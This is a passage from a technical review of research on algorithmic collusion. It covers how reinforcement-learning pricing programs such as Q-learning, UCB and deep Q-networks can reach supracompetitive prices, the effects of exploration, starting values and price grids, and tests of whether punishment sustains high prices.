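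Calvano and colleagues concede that even if each period lasted only a few minutes, convergence would take several years or more. Hettich (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Insights from Deep Learning*, calculates the time for Amazon, whose system allowed at most 30 price updates an hour. At that rate, 850,000 periods take more than three years. Most price changes on Amazon came more than 30 minutes apart, and at one change every half hour, 850,000 periods take 48 years. The average product stayed on sale for only 15 to 30 days, which allows at most 21,600 periods even at the maximum rate.

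Faster software cannot shorten a period indefinitely because, as Frick notes, customers need time to respond to the new price and the firm needs time to see the resulting profit. Trading in financial markets is much faster, and Calvano and colleagues suggest that millions of interactions could happen there in days or even hours.

### Training before entering the market

Firms could also train their programs offline, in a simulated market. Calvano and colleagues compare this to AlphaGo, the Go program, which trained against itself for weeks before it faced professional players. Their own pricing programs need only a few seconds of computing time per session. If most of the learning can happen this way, the programs could begin colluding as soon as firms start using them.

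A Go program can practise on the real game, because the rules are known and the board is always the same. A pricing program needs a simulated market, whose accuracy depends on the firm's estimate of how customers respond to prices. The firm can improve this estimate only by charging real customers different prices and seeing what they buy, so some of the slow learning has to happen in the real market. Den Boer and colleagues cite work by Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn in which collusion broke down when programs moved from the training environment to a different market.

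The simulated market must also include a rival. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that different sets of players may learn to coordinate in different ways. When they paired their trained programs with new partners, the programs lost most of their coordination, although they relearned it in less than a tenth of the original time. A firm could try to train against a copy of its competitor's program, but it would have to know which program that is. Offline training therefore works best when the firm supplies knowledge of demand and the rival, which weakens the claim that collusion is spontaneous.

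### Algorithms that learn faster

Q-learning is slow partly because each experience changes only one entry in the table, so a program learns nothing about charging 1.74 from charging 1.70. Hettich replaced the table with a neural network, called a deep Q-network, which takes the previous prices as input and estimates the value of each of the 15 possible prices. The network has 1,647 adjustable numbers instead of 3,375 separate entries, so each update also affects the estimates for similar prices. The program stores its last 5,000 experiences and learns from random samples of them, so it can use an experience more than once.

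In Hettich's two-firm market, prices fell towards the Nash price, then began to rise after about 20,000 periods. Δ averaged 63 percent over the last 5,000 periods of runs lasting 100,000. Hettich's own Q-learning programs reached 67 percent in runs of a million periods. At Amazon's maximum rate, prices would begin to rise after about 28 days, and a run of 100,000 periods would take about 139 days. Even 28 days is close to the longest average time that products stayed on sale.

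The gain in speed depended on tuning. Hettich searched for suitable values of the learning rate and the number of stored experiences, and when the store was too small, profits stayed near the Nash level. In larger markets, running the programs for up to 500,000 periods did not raise Δ significantly. To test for punishment, Hettich forced one program to cut its price to the Nash level. On average the rival cut its price too, and prices were close to their earlier level after five periods. The profits and responses are averages over 50 runs, so they don't show how many pairs had learned to make price cuts unprofitable.

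Frick trained 100 pairs of agents for 50,000 periods, which is about six years if a period is an hour. The agents used an algorithm called soft actor-critic, in which one neural network estimates the value of a price and another chooses prices from a continuous range. The algorithm also learns how much to experiment in each situation instead of following a fixed schedule. Frick then froze both agents' pricing rules and tested each agent by forcing it to charge, for one period, the price that would earn the most against its rival's last price. This deviation was unprofitable in 36 percent of the tests.

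Frick's abstract describes the 36 percent as a share of simulations, but the test counts the two agents in each pair separately. The share of pairs in which neither agent gained is therefore at most 36 percent. The figure also did not rise steadily with training. It was 41 percent at period 10,000, when prices were still close to the Nash price, and 29 percent at period 30,000. Near the Nash price, a firm has little to gain from any change, so an unprofitable price cut there is weak evidence of punishment.

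Profits were also modest, with Δ averaging about 30 percent and ranging from 10 to 60 percent. Pricing at random would have produced 40 percent. Frick's programs needed roughly a twentieth of the time Q-learning takes, but most pairs either did not deter the tested price cut or did so at prices well below the monopoly level. When the price cut did pay, the gain was typically only hundredths of a percent.

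*Tacit collusion by pricing algorithms* (Bhole and Surana, 2025) reports a much greater increase in speed. In simulated competition among seven algorithms, prices became supracompetitive in less than a thousandth of the time that earlier studies needed. Measured against 850,000 periods, that would be fewer than 850, or about five weeks of hourly pricing. The abstract does not give the share of runs that reached such prices. It describes the best-performing algorithms as nice, forgiving, provocable and flexible. Retaliation fits the economic definition of collusion, but if a designer builds it into an algorithm, the algorithm has not discovered it by trial and error.

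Faster learning can also lead to competitive prices. Frick discusses work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which each program uses some economic knowledge to estimate what every possible price would have earned, and updates its estimates for all prices at once. These programs learn far faster than ordinary Q-learning programs and typically settle at the Nash price.

Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation, a method that learns only from the results of its current pricing rule. It reached a Δ above 80 percent in about 5,000 periods, or seven months of hourly pricing. These programs charged high prices whatever the rival did, so a rival could have undercut them without provoking punishment.

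## Exploration settings, starting values and price ranges

Before running a simulation, the experimenter has to choose how quickly exploration declines, the starting values in the programs' tables and the prices the firms may charge. A real firm would face the same decisions without knowing its demand. If the high prices or collusive strategies appear only under some of these settings, the finding depends on the experimental design and may not hold for reinforcement learners in general.

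### How quickly exploration declines

In the two-price game of den Boer and colleagues, collusive equilibria became rare when exploration declined quickly. The values of β in that game are hard to compare with those in the 15-price game, because a larger table needs more exploration. Calvano and colleagues provide a common measure, ν, the average number of times that random choices alone would visit each entry. For two firms with m prices and a one-period memory,

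ν = (m − 1)² / (m⁵ · [1 − exp(−3β)])

In the two-price game, ν is about 10,000 visits per entry at β = 10⁻⁶, 100 at 10⁻⁴, 10 at 10⁻³ and 1 at 10⁻². Calvano and colleagues' 15-price experiments ranged from about 4 visits to 450. In den Boer and colleagues' experiments, 55 percent of pairs reached a collusive equilibrium at 10,000 visits per entry, and 16 percent did at 10. The two games may not respond to ν in the same way, but equilibrium play also became rare at the low end of Calvano and colleagues' range, while the profit gain Δ stayed at 70 percent or more. How fast exploration declines therefore matters much more for whether programs learn a collusive strategy than for whether they earn high profits.

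Calvano and colleagues found that the firms' profits were highest with extensive exploration and a low learning rate, but fell when either setting was taken too far. One reason too much exploration lowers profits is that each program's random prices add noise that makes it harder for its rival to learn.

Other researchers think that too little exploration causes the high prices. In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, Abada and Lambin (2023) simulated programs that operate batteries and know only past market prices and their own payoffs. The programs quickly reached decisions that looked collusive, and Abada and Lambin argue that imperfect exploration, rather than sophisticated strategy, could be responsible. They also found that a regulator could make the market more competitive by intervening while the programs learn. In a follow-up, *Collusion by mistake*,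 Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) report that more thorough exploration makes such programs compete.

This seems to conflict with the two-price results, in which slower declines in exploration produced more collusion, because the two groups are measuring different things. A program that has explored too little may keep its price high because it has never discovered that a cut would raise its profit. More exploration corrects that mistake, but it also gives a pair of programs more chances to discover a rule such as win-stay-lose-shift, under which a cut really is unprofitable. Abada and Lambin's explanation fits the fast end of Calvano and colleagues' range, where profits were high and equilibria were rare, but it is less convincing at the slow end, where equilibrium play was much more common.

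The prices that the programs try also matter. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which collusion was fragile when exploration favoured low prices. In the baseline game, programs explore by drawing at random from a list of prices, most of which are above the Nash price, so their exploration favours high prices.

### Exploration that never stops

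Letting exploration decline to zero makes sense only if the market never changes. Real demand changes, so a firm would probably want its program to keep experimenting, even though a constant ε of 0.1 led to much less collusion in the two-price game.

Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, studied constant exploration in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with programs that remember one period. A pair never settles permanently, because an unlucky series of random prices can always change which action a program prefers. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore measured the share of time that pairs spend using cooperative rules, instead of the share of pairs that end up with them. They found that cooperative rules can dominate even though exploration never stops.

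Meylahn and Schäfer explain this by how easily random events can dislodge a pair of programs from an equilibrium. Once a program has learned accurate values, its preferred action has a higher table entry than the alternative. The larger the gap, the more bad luck it takes to reverse their order. They compared these gaps for win-stay-lose-shift and for always defecting, and derived a boundary that predicts which rule will dominate. The boundary predicted the outcome of their simulations well, with F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy on which 1 is perfect) between 0.85 and 0.95.

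The same reasoning applies to the two-price pricing game. If both firms always charge the low price, a firm that switches to the high price for one period loses 0.2229 − 0.1180, or about 0.105, and its rival's later prices stay the same. Under win-stay-lose-shift, a firm that undercuts after a period of matching prices gains 0.030 now and loses 0.109 next period, so the gap is only 0.079. With ε at 0.1, the gaps become about 0.101 and 0.048. Always charging the low price is then roughly twice as hard to dislodge, which fits the low level of collusion that den Boer and colleagues found. In a game with a larger reward for mutual cooperation, win-stay-lose-shift could be the harder one to dislodge.

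These results also limit the scope of an earlier theoretical argument that learners who never stop experimenting spend nearly all their time at the one-shot Nash equilibrium. Meylahn and Schäfer note that, in the prisoner's dilemma, this argument applies to learners without memory. Learners with memory need not spend nearly all their time there, although the payoffs of the standard pricing game do not favour other outcomes.

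### Starting values that replace exploration

The baseline starting values are based on a rival that chooses at random. Calvano and colleagues also tried values based on a rival that always charges the Nash price and on one that plays grim trigger. These two alternatives produced the lowest profit gains, though Δ was still well above 70 percent. When they set every starting value to the same very high number and turned off random exploration, the programs colluded almost perfectly.

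High starting values, which computer scientists call optimistic initialization, make a program explore without any random choices. Suppose all eight entries in the two-price game start at 10. No sequence of profits is worth that much, since even earning 0.3679 in every period is worth only 7.36. If both firms charge the high price, the entry for that price becomes

0.85 · 10 + 0.15 · (0.3375 + 0.95 · 10) ≈ 9.976

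The entry for the low price is still 10, so the program charges the low price the next time it is in the same state. If both firms do so and earn 0.2229, that entry falls to about 9.958, and the program returns to the high price. At first, every price does worse than its entry implies, so the program keeps switching until its entries have fallen to realistic levels.

The design of the experiment suggests why Δ was then almost perfect. Both programs began with identical tables, and Calvano and colleagues had them choose the lowest price in a tie. With no random choices, both would start at the lowest price, earn the same profit and revise their tables in the same way, so they would charge the same price in every later period. Each program would then compare only outcomes in which both firms charge the same price, and profit in those outcomes is highest close to the monopoly price. Neither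 would find out what it could earn by undercutting a rival that kept its price high. If this explanation is right, the highest Δ in the paper is weak evidence that the programs had learned a collusive strategy.

### Separating genuine from spurious collusion

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had found that high starting values led to high prices even among programs with no memory. In their 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues compared high starting values with random exploration to find out when collusion is spurious and when it is genuine. They used a market in which the products are perfect substitutes, each unit costs 1 to produce and customers will pay up to 2. Competition should push the price down to about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. They averaged the results of 1,000 simulations for each setting.

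Programs without memory almost always settled at a price of 1.07, and never more than one step above it, when they explored randomly, but they settled well above cost when they began with high starting values. When Calvano and colleagues combined the two methods, prices moved closer to cost as the weight on random exploration increased.

Calvano and colleagues then gave the programs a one-period memory and varied the discount factor δ. With high starting values, prices were high even when δ was close to zero. With random exploration, prices were competitive at low δ and rose as δ increased, until the programs earned more than 80 percent of monopoly profit. The researchers also forced the trained programs to cut prices. Rivals punished the cuts in the sessions with random exploration and high prices, but not in the sessions with high starting values where the programs had no memory or δ was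 close to zero.

Calvano and colleagues conclude that patient programs that explore at random can learn genuine collusion, and that the spurious kind seems to come from high starting values. The comparison across values of δ is better evidence for this than the comparison between programs with and without memory, because changing δ doesn't change the size of the table. But both comparisons test the learning method, not the rules a particular pair has learned. A method that leads to competitive prices when collusion is impossible could still produce some pairs whose high prices are mistakes. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso dispute the "genuine" label for patient programs, arguing that deviations more elaborate than a single price cut are usually profitable.

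The accepted manuscript of the 2023 paper gives β as 4 × 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the value in the main 2020 experiment. At that rate of decay, a program makes only about 2,500 random choices per session. That may be enough for a memoryless program, which has 15 table entries to learn, but a program with memory has 3,375. If the figure isn't a misprint, the patient programs with memory explored very little at random before reaching their supposedly genuine collusion.

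The 2020 result with near-perfect profits is hard to classify. Those programs were patient and had memory, so punishment was possible. But the later experiments showed that high starting values raise prices even when punishment cannot matter, so a high Δ obtained in this way doesn't show that the threat of punishment kept prices up.

Waltman and Kaymak's memoryless firms used a different rule for random exploration and did not need high starting values to restrict their output. Calvano and colleagues also revisited this study and think exploration declined too quickly for the firms to learn properly. Experiments therefore need enough random exploration to prevent spurious collusion.

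### Which prices the firms may charge

To draw up the baseline price list, Calvano and colleagues first calculated the Nash and monopoly prices. They then extended the range between them by 10 percent at each end and divided it into 15 evenly spaced prices. Thirteen of the 15 are above the Nash price. The average is 1.699, exactly halfway between the Nash and monopoly prices, so two programs that choose at random already have a collusion index (CI) of 0.5. Each earns 0.2799 per period, compared with a Nash profit of 0.2229. In terms of the profit gain,

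Δ = (0.2799 − 0.2229) / (0.3375 − 0.2229) ≈ 0.50

Programs that have learned nothing can thus get half of the possible gain from collusion. Den Boer and colleagues argue that this explains any extra profit that comes early enough to matter to the firm.

Den Boer and colleagues proposed an alternative list of 15 prices from about 1.06 to 1.89, centred on the Nash price and with the unit cost as a lower limit. Random pricing on this list earns 0.1723, about 22 percent less than the Nash profit, which gives a Δ of about −0.44. Widening the range can also lower the profit from random pricing, even if the average price doesn't change, because very high prices sell little and very low ones earn little on each sale. When they extended the original list by 100 percent at each end instead of 10, the average stayed at 1.699, but this profit fell to 0.1916.

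Den Boer and colleagues see no obvious reason for both firms to choose a price list that leans high unless the firms already know demand or intend to charge more than the competitive price. This is a fair objection to the claim that the programs start with no knowledge of the market. Their own list isn't neutral either, since a firm would need to know the Nash price to centre the list on it.

Profits after training depend less on the range. When Calvano and colleagues extended the list down to just below cost, Δ fell but stayed above 60 percent. The trained programs did not settle on the very low prices, so those prices mattered mainly during learning. The range had a larger effect when learning went badly. Den Boer and colleagues think the baseline list kept Δ high even for very patient programs. When they switched to prices centred on the Nash price, Δ fell much further as δ approached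 1.

The price list also affects the starting values. In the baseline, the price with the highest starting value is 1.58, the best price against a rival that picks prices at random. It is about a quarter of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price.

### Finer price lists

A longer list gives a program more ways to undercut its rival by a small amount, and a much larger table to fill. With m prices the table has m³ entries, so going from 15 prices to 100 increases it from 3,375 entries to a million. Two studies tried this and reported very different results. Calvano and colleagues found that Δ was still 70 percent with 100 prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs for each list length and found that CI fell sharply:

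| Number of prices | Entries in each table | Average updates per entry in 2 million periods | CI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3,375 | 593 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 16 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 8,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

Part of the difference arises because CI and Δ use different scales. If both firms charge the same price, a CI of 0.24 corresponds to a Δ of about 37 percent. The comparison at 100 prices is therefore between Δ values of about 37 percent and 70 percent, which is still a large difference.

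Differences in training probably explain much of the rest. Calvano and colleagues kept β at its baseline value but let each session run until the programs had settled. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped every session after two million periods and restarted play from a random state every 10,000 periods. They also trained five pairs under rules closer to those of Calvano and colleagues, but only with 15 prices.

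Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that a finer list weakens coordination because it spreads the same exploration over more states, and that prices remain supracompetitive even on the finest list. But two updates per entry are too few for much learning, and the results at 100 and 200 prices look like the starting values. If these programs began with the baseline table, the price with the highest starting value was about 1.58, which corresponds to a CI of 0.23 or 0.24. The standard deviation between pairs was also below 0.003 on both lists, compared with 0.13 at 15 prices. Pairs that had learned from their own random histories would be unlikely to agree so closely. The high prices on the finest lists may therefore come mostly from the price range and the starting table rather than from learning.

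The two studies are compatible if long price lists mainly slow learning down. Given as much time as they need, programs with 100 prices earn somewhat less than programs with 15, but still much more than the Nash profit. They don't reach that level when the number of periods is fixed. A firm that prices in whole cents would have 55 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. This is close to the 50-price case, in which CI was 0.33 after two million periods, or 228 years at one price change an hour.

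## Theories of high prices without threats

Several studies have found high prices among programs that cannot punish a rival, or that ignore future profit and so have no reason to fear punishment. Researchers have proposed different explanations, which lead to different predictions about how common such prices are.

### Learning only from the price charged

Ordinary Q-learning revises only its estimate for the price just charged. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) call this asynchronous updating. They compared it with synchronous updating, in which a program also calculates what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price and revises all its estimates at once.

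In the two-price game, two programs with no memory and a discount factor of zero can get stuck at the high price. Each program stores one estimate per price of its profit in the current period. Suppose both have learned 0.3375 for the high price and 0.2229 for the low one, because they happened to try each price at the same time. Neither has tried the low price while its rival charged the high one, so its estimate for the low price doesn't reflect the profit from undercutting. Without further experiments, both will keep charging the high price, because they earn the estimated 0.3375 each time and never update the estimate for the low price.

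If the programs update synchronously, each calculates that the low price would have earned 0.3679. With a learning rate of 0.15, the entry for the low price passes 0.3375 after ten periods, and both programs switch. They now earn 0.2229 and calculate that the high price would have earned 0.1180 against a low-priced rival, so they don't switch back.

Asker and colleagues simulated a larger version of this market. Two firms with a unit cost of 2 sell identical products to customers who will pay up to 10. Each firm's program chooses from 100 prices, has no memory, and ignores future profit. The Nash prices are 2.03 and 2.13. With asynchronous updating, the median price over 100 runs was 8.34 and the lowest was 5.06. With synchronous updating, all 100 runs reached 2.13 after about 105 periods. In one asynchronous run, both firms settled at 8.89 and earned about 3.4 each, although either could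 have earned about 6.8 by lowering its price one step.

Calculating these alternative profits exactly requires knowing demand and the rival's price. Asker and colleagues also tried programs given only the rule that raising a price never increases sales. Final prices then ranged from 2.03 to 3.84, with a median of 2.13. This suggests that asynchronous updating should raise prices much less when firms build even basic economic knowledge into their software.

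The number of firms also matters. In the longer paper, *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (2023), the share of asynchronous runs that ended above the Nash price fell from 100 percent with two firms to 72 percent with three, 20 percent with four and 0.1 percent with ten. But when the firms sold differentiated products, the share was still 61 percent with six firms.

All these programs began with high starting values. In *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021), an earlier version of their 2023 reply, Calvano and colleagues blame those values for the high prices. When Asker and colleagues added random experiments for 10,000 periods, the median price fell from 8.03 to 4.15. That was still about twice the Nash price, and Calvano and colleagues think the starting values kept it that high.

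But in the runs with the most experimentation, the programs tried every price at least 48 times. After 48 updates at their learning rate of 0.1, a starting value has less than 1 percent of the weight in an estimate, so starting values are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Calvano and colleagues' memoryless programs, which priced competitively, also had an easier task. They chose among 15 prices instead of 100 and, at the reported settings, tried each one at random about 170 times.

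Asker and colleagues then gave asynchronous programs a one-period memory and a list of 25 prices. The median price was 8.75 when the programs ignored future profit and 10, the monopoly price, when δ was 0.95. The highest Nash price on this list is about 2.5, so most of the increase above the Nash price occurred even when the threat of punishment could have no effect.

### Estimates that move together

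In the basic version of Asker and colleagues' simulation, programs eventually stop trying other prices, so a mistaken estimate can last forever. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, show that mistakes can persist even if programs never stop experimenting. They studied Q-learning programs with no memory and a constant exploration rate ε in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players have $2 each and decide whether to pay it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. If both pay in, each ends up with 2g. If only one does, that player gets g and the other gets 2 + g. If neither pays in, both keep their $2.

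A player always does better by keeping the money, but the programs often learned to pay in when g was high. When both are paying in, each occasionally keeps its money at random and earns more, so its estimate for keeping rises until one program switches. The other then earns much less from paying in and soon switches too. Once both are keeping their money, their estimates for keeping fall quickly because they update them in most periods. They rarely try paying in, so their estimates for paying in stay close to what they earned when both did it. Paying in soon looks better again, and both programs return to it at about the same time, so neither pays in alone for long enough to learn how little that earns.

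Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. They proved that it can last only if exploration is below a threshold:

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g)

At g = 1.8, the threshold is about 0.67, far above the exploration rates researchers normally use. At ε = 0.1, coupling is possible once g exceeds about 1.1. With the profits from the two-price pricing game, the same equations give a threshold of about 0.39. Below the threshold, the starting estimates determine whether the programs become coupled or learn to keep their money. Coupled programs contribute between half and all of the time.

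The proof treats learning as a smooth process made up of many tiny updates, and assumes that both programs start with the same estimates. When the starting estimates differ, the system behaves chaotically, although Banchio and Mantegazza found similar average behaviour in simulations. They derived their formula for the time spent in each state only for equal exploration rates. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) uses simulations to study unequal rates.

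Coupling doesn't require memory or observing the rival's actions, which suggests it could be widespread. But low exploration alone doesn't guarantee it. In Calvano and colleagues' 15-price market, exploration fell to almost zero, yet the memoryless programs earned only slightly more than the spacing of the price list would explain.

### When Q-learning provably reaches competitive prices

When two programs learn against each other, the available proofs of convergence depend on how evenly they learn about different prices.

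Asker and colleagues proved that when programs ignore future profit and update synchronously, they can settle only at a Nash equilibrium of the one-time game. With asynchronous updating and sufficiently varied starting values, they can settle at any price on the list. The first result does not establish whether synchronous programs settle at all.

Banchio and Mantegazza go further for programs without memory. If a program learns about every action at the same rate and one action is always best, the program learns to prefer that action, whatever algorithm its opponent uses. Many pricing games have no such action, but they proved that when all the programs in these games learn this way and explore little, they end up preferring actions that survive the repeated removal of inferior ones. In Asker and colleagues' 100-price market, this leaves only the two Nash prices. If the programs learn about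 different actions at different rates, coupling is possible in any prisoner's dilemma for some combinations of those rates.

These guarantees do not extend to programs that both remember past prices and value future profit. When Asker and colleagues gave synchronous programs a one-period memory and a δ of 0.95, the median price was 6.25, well above the Nash level. Such a program can calculate what a different price would have earned today, but not what would have happened afterwards. Because it has stopped charging that other price, its estimate of the later profits comes from its starting values and past experiments. A program may therefore avoid a price cut either because its rival would punish it or because its estimate is out of date.

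### Experiments that coincide

Lambin gives simultaneous experiments a larger role. The abstract of *Less than meets the eye* (2024) disputes Calvano and colleagues' claim that rewards and punishments sustain high prices. It attributes both the high prices and the apparent punishments to simultaneous experiments and slowly changing estimates.

The two-price game shows how coinciding experiments could raise prices. Suppose two short-sighted, memoryless programs both charge the low price. Their entries are 0.2229 for the low price and 0.1180 for the high one, both correct against a low-priced rival. The learning rate is 0.5. If both happen to try the high price in the same period, each earns 0.3375, and the entry for the high price becomes

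0.5 · 0.1180 + 0.5 · 0.3375 ≈ 0.228

This is more than 0.2229, so both programs keep charging the high price, and the entry for that price rises towards 0.3375. One program would then have to try the low price three times while the other charged the high one to learn that undercutting is more profitable.

With a learning rate of 0.15, the same coincidence raises the entry only to 0.151, and both programs go back to the low price. Waltman and Kaymak's proof for memoryless firms also required a high enough learning rate. A longer price list makes high prices less likely to arise this way, because the programs will rarely try the same high price at the same time.

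Experiments can also coincide when a program has a fixed rule for choosing them. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, studied firms that treat pricing as a bandit problem, which means repeatedly choosing among options with unknown payoffs. Each firm ignores its rival and attributes any effect of the rival's price to random noise. The firms use a standard algorithm called UCB, for upper confidence bound, which gives each price a score in period t:

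score = average profit so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here n is the number of times the firm has charged that price. The second term gives a bonus to prices the firm has rarely tried. The firm charges the price with the highest score, so it chooses at random only between tied prices.

Hansen, Misra and Pai proved that two such firms with two prices and no noise in their profits charge the same price in every period from the third onwards. Each firm tries both prices in the first two periods. If they try them in the same order, both record the same profits. If they try them in opposite orders, each undercuts the other once, so their records still match and they make the same choices from then on. They mostly see what each price earns when both charge it, and the share of periods in which they charge the low price falls to zero.

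When profits are noisy, the firms' records differ and the coordination weakens. Hansen, Misra and Pai simulated two firms that each used a tuned version of UCB to choose among 91 prices. The Nash price was 0.40 and the monopoly price was 0.80. After two million periods, the median price was 0.47 in the noisiest market and 0.75 in the least noisy. The two firms' prices were within a cent of each other in 3 percent of runs in the noisiest market and 69 percent in the least noisy.

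When prices move together, customers seem less sensitive to price than they are. In this market, a firm that raises its price by 0.10 loses 0.09 units of sales if it does so alone, but only 0.03 if its rival raises its price by the same amount. When the two prices rise together, a firm that ignores its rival's price concludes that it loses few sales by raising its own.

In this account, a program doesn't need to store past prices or observe the rival's price, but the firms must choose their experiments in similar ways. When Hansen, Misra and Pai replaced UCB with ε-greedy exploration at ε = 0.01, the median price stayed at 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level. These ε-greedy programs did not show the same kind of coupling as Banchio and Mantegazza's, possibly because they averaged all past profits for each price instead of giving recent profits more weight.

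Hansen, Misra and Pai also looked at the top two sellers of 830 Amazon products. They used the variation in new reviews as a rough measure of how unpredictable demand was. For products with the steadiest demand, the two sellers' prices tended to be more closely correlated, and higher relative to other sellers' prices. This fits the theory, but the researchers did not know which algorithms the sellers used or what their costs were.

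### A learner facing a fixed pricing rule

In the explanations so far, high prices depend on the programs failing to learn what a price cut would earn. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices can be high even if neither firm makes this mistake. In its model, two sellers with no costs compete for a fixed amount of demand, and the cheaper one makes the whole sale. They choose from evenly spaced prices up to 1, the monopoly price. Nash prices are at most two steps above zero, so they approach zero as the steps get smaller.

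In a model studied by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, the first of two sellers uses a no-regret algorithm. In the long run, its average profit is at least what it could have earned by always charging the best single price, given its rival's prices. The second seller may use any strategy that earns at least as much as choosing a price uniformly at random in every period. The researchers prove that the average price then stays above a fixed fraction of the monopoly price, however many prices the sellers can choose from, and that both sellers earn a fixed fraction of monopoly profit.

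If the second seller sets its price uniformly at random between 0 and 1, a price of p lets the first seller undercut it with probability 1 − p. The first seller then earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 0.5, so it learns to charge 0.5 and earns 0.25. The second seller makes the sale when its price is below 0.5 and earns 0.125 on average. Customers therefore pay 0.375 on average, even though the second seller never responds to the first seller's price.

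The proof guarantees the second seller only 6/625 of monopoly profit, or about 1 percent. In numerical calculations with up to 200 prices, the best fixed distribution did much better, with an average price above two-thirds of the monopoly price.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also found an equilibrium of this kind. The first seller's algorithm must meet a stricter standard called no swap regret, which means it could not have earned noticeably more by replacing every use of one price with another. If the second seller uses the best fixed distribution of prices, neither seller can gain more than a negligible amount per period by switching to any other algorithm, including one with memory and threats.

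The theorem covers many learning algorithms, and a version of it holds when customers respond less sharply to price differences. But it assumes the learner gets more feedback than ordinary Q-learning does, including what its other prices would have earned. It also requires the two sellers to behave differently from each other. If both use mean-based algorithms, a common type of no-regret algorithm, prices become competitive. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) adds that high prices cannot last if both sellers meet the stricter standard, which it calls vanishing calibrated regret. It proposes an audit that the second seller would fail because its pricing does not meet this standard.

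"Without threats" also needs qualification. In the numerical solution with 100 prices, the learner settles at 0.98, while the second seller draws from a range of mostly lower prices and earns about 0.36 per period. The second seller could initially earn 0.97 per period by always charging 0.97, but the learner would soon cut its own price. The second seller keeps its prices high because of how the learner would react, even though neither is programmed to make threats.

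### Whether to call it collusion

Calvano and colleagues consider the high prices of memoryless or short-sighted programs spurious collusion. Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025), in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, also require strategies that depend on the past for collusion. They warn that high prices may instead come from unstable learning or the details of an algorithm.

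Banchio and Mantegazza classify coupling as collusion. They argue that its outcomes look the same as those of firms that use rewards and punishments while observing each other imperfectly. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition of collusion may need to include strategies without explicit threats, since the sellers they study charge high prices while each does the best it can against the other.

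Calvano and colleagues expected firms to discard software that kept prices high by mistake, but a firm may have little reason to upgrade. Suppose the two short-sighted programs discussed earlier are charging the high price, with a learning rate of 0.15, and one firm switches to synchronous updating. Once its program starts undercutting, the firm gains 0.0304 per period for five periods. By then the rival's entry for the high price has fallen below 0.2229, and the rival also charges the low price. The first firm now earns 0.1146 less per period than before the upgrade, so it loses its gain within two periods.

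The rival in this example has no memory and isn't trying to punish anyone, but a firm that foresaw the rival's response would keep the old software. Hansen, Misra and Pai raise the similar possibility that firms jointly have an incentive to be "willfully misspecified". High prices that began as a learning error could then last because the firms choose not to correct it.

The cause of high prices still affects what a regulator or platform can do about them. Banchio and Mantegazza show that a market designer can remove coupling by giving programs enough feedback about what other actions would have earned. This feedback would work less well against a reward-punishment scheme, because a patient firm may know what it would gain immediately from a price cut and still expect to lose more later.

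## Tests of whether punishment sustains the high prices

If the threat of a price war keeps prices high, undercutting should set one off. But programs that have settled at high prices no longer undercut each other, so researchers have to make one of them do it. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues used an impulse-response test, in which they took pairs of programs that had finished learning, forced one to change its price for a single period, and then let both follow their learned rules again.

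### The response to a forced price cut

In the main version of the test, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price to the level that would earn it the most in that period. Its rival typically cut its own price in the next period, and both prices then rose gradually, in most cases returning to their old level within five to seven periods. The cut lost money in more than 95 percent of cases, because the profit given up during the price war exceeded the extra profit at the start. They repeated the test with every other possible price cut, and these almost always lost money too.

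Pairs in which both programs had settled at a price of 1.78 are typical. Whether the forced program cut its price to 1.43 or only to 1.74, its rival responded with a cut of about 13 percent on average, to roughly 1.54. Once the forced program could choose again, it moved to just above its rival's price, which meant raising its price after a large forced cut and lowering it further after a small one. On average, the forced program lost 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit.

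These price wars were milder than many textbook punishments. Average prices stayed well above the Nash price, and Calvano and colleagues never observed grim trigger. They explain that if a pair of programs had used grim trigger, a random price cut during learning would eventually have set it off. Both programs would then have kept their prices low until further experiments happened to raise them.

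Prices could recover after a cut without any punishment, because the two programs might form a stable system that returns to its resting point after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues argue against this explanation by pointing to the small cuts. After a cut from 1.78 to 1.74, both programs lowered their prices to about 1.55 before raising them again. They argue that this overshooting is hard to explain as a mechanical return but makes sense as punishment.

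The argument is weaker because the programs don't treat nearby prices as similar. A Q-learning table has a separate row for each pair of prices, so the rules can respond to 1.78 and 1.74 quite differently from how they respond to 1.78 and 1.78. Calvano and colleagues averaged the rules of programs that had settled at the same long-run prices. The average rule charges a high price after those prices and much lower prices after any others. With rules like this, even a tiny disturbance leads to a large price drop, whether or not the drop deters price cutting.

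Across their learning settings, Calvano and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.76 between the size of the rival's price cut and the profit gain Δ, which they count as further evidence of genuine collusion. Some of the correlation may arise because higher prices have further to fall. Rivals that had been charging 1.62 cut their price by 4 to 8 percent, and rivals at 1.97 cut theirs by 17 to 21 percent, so both groups ended up at roughly 1.5 to 1.65.

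### A pair that passes the test without being in equilibrium

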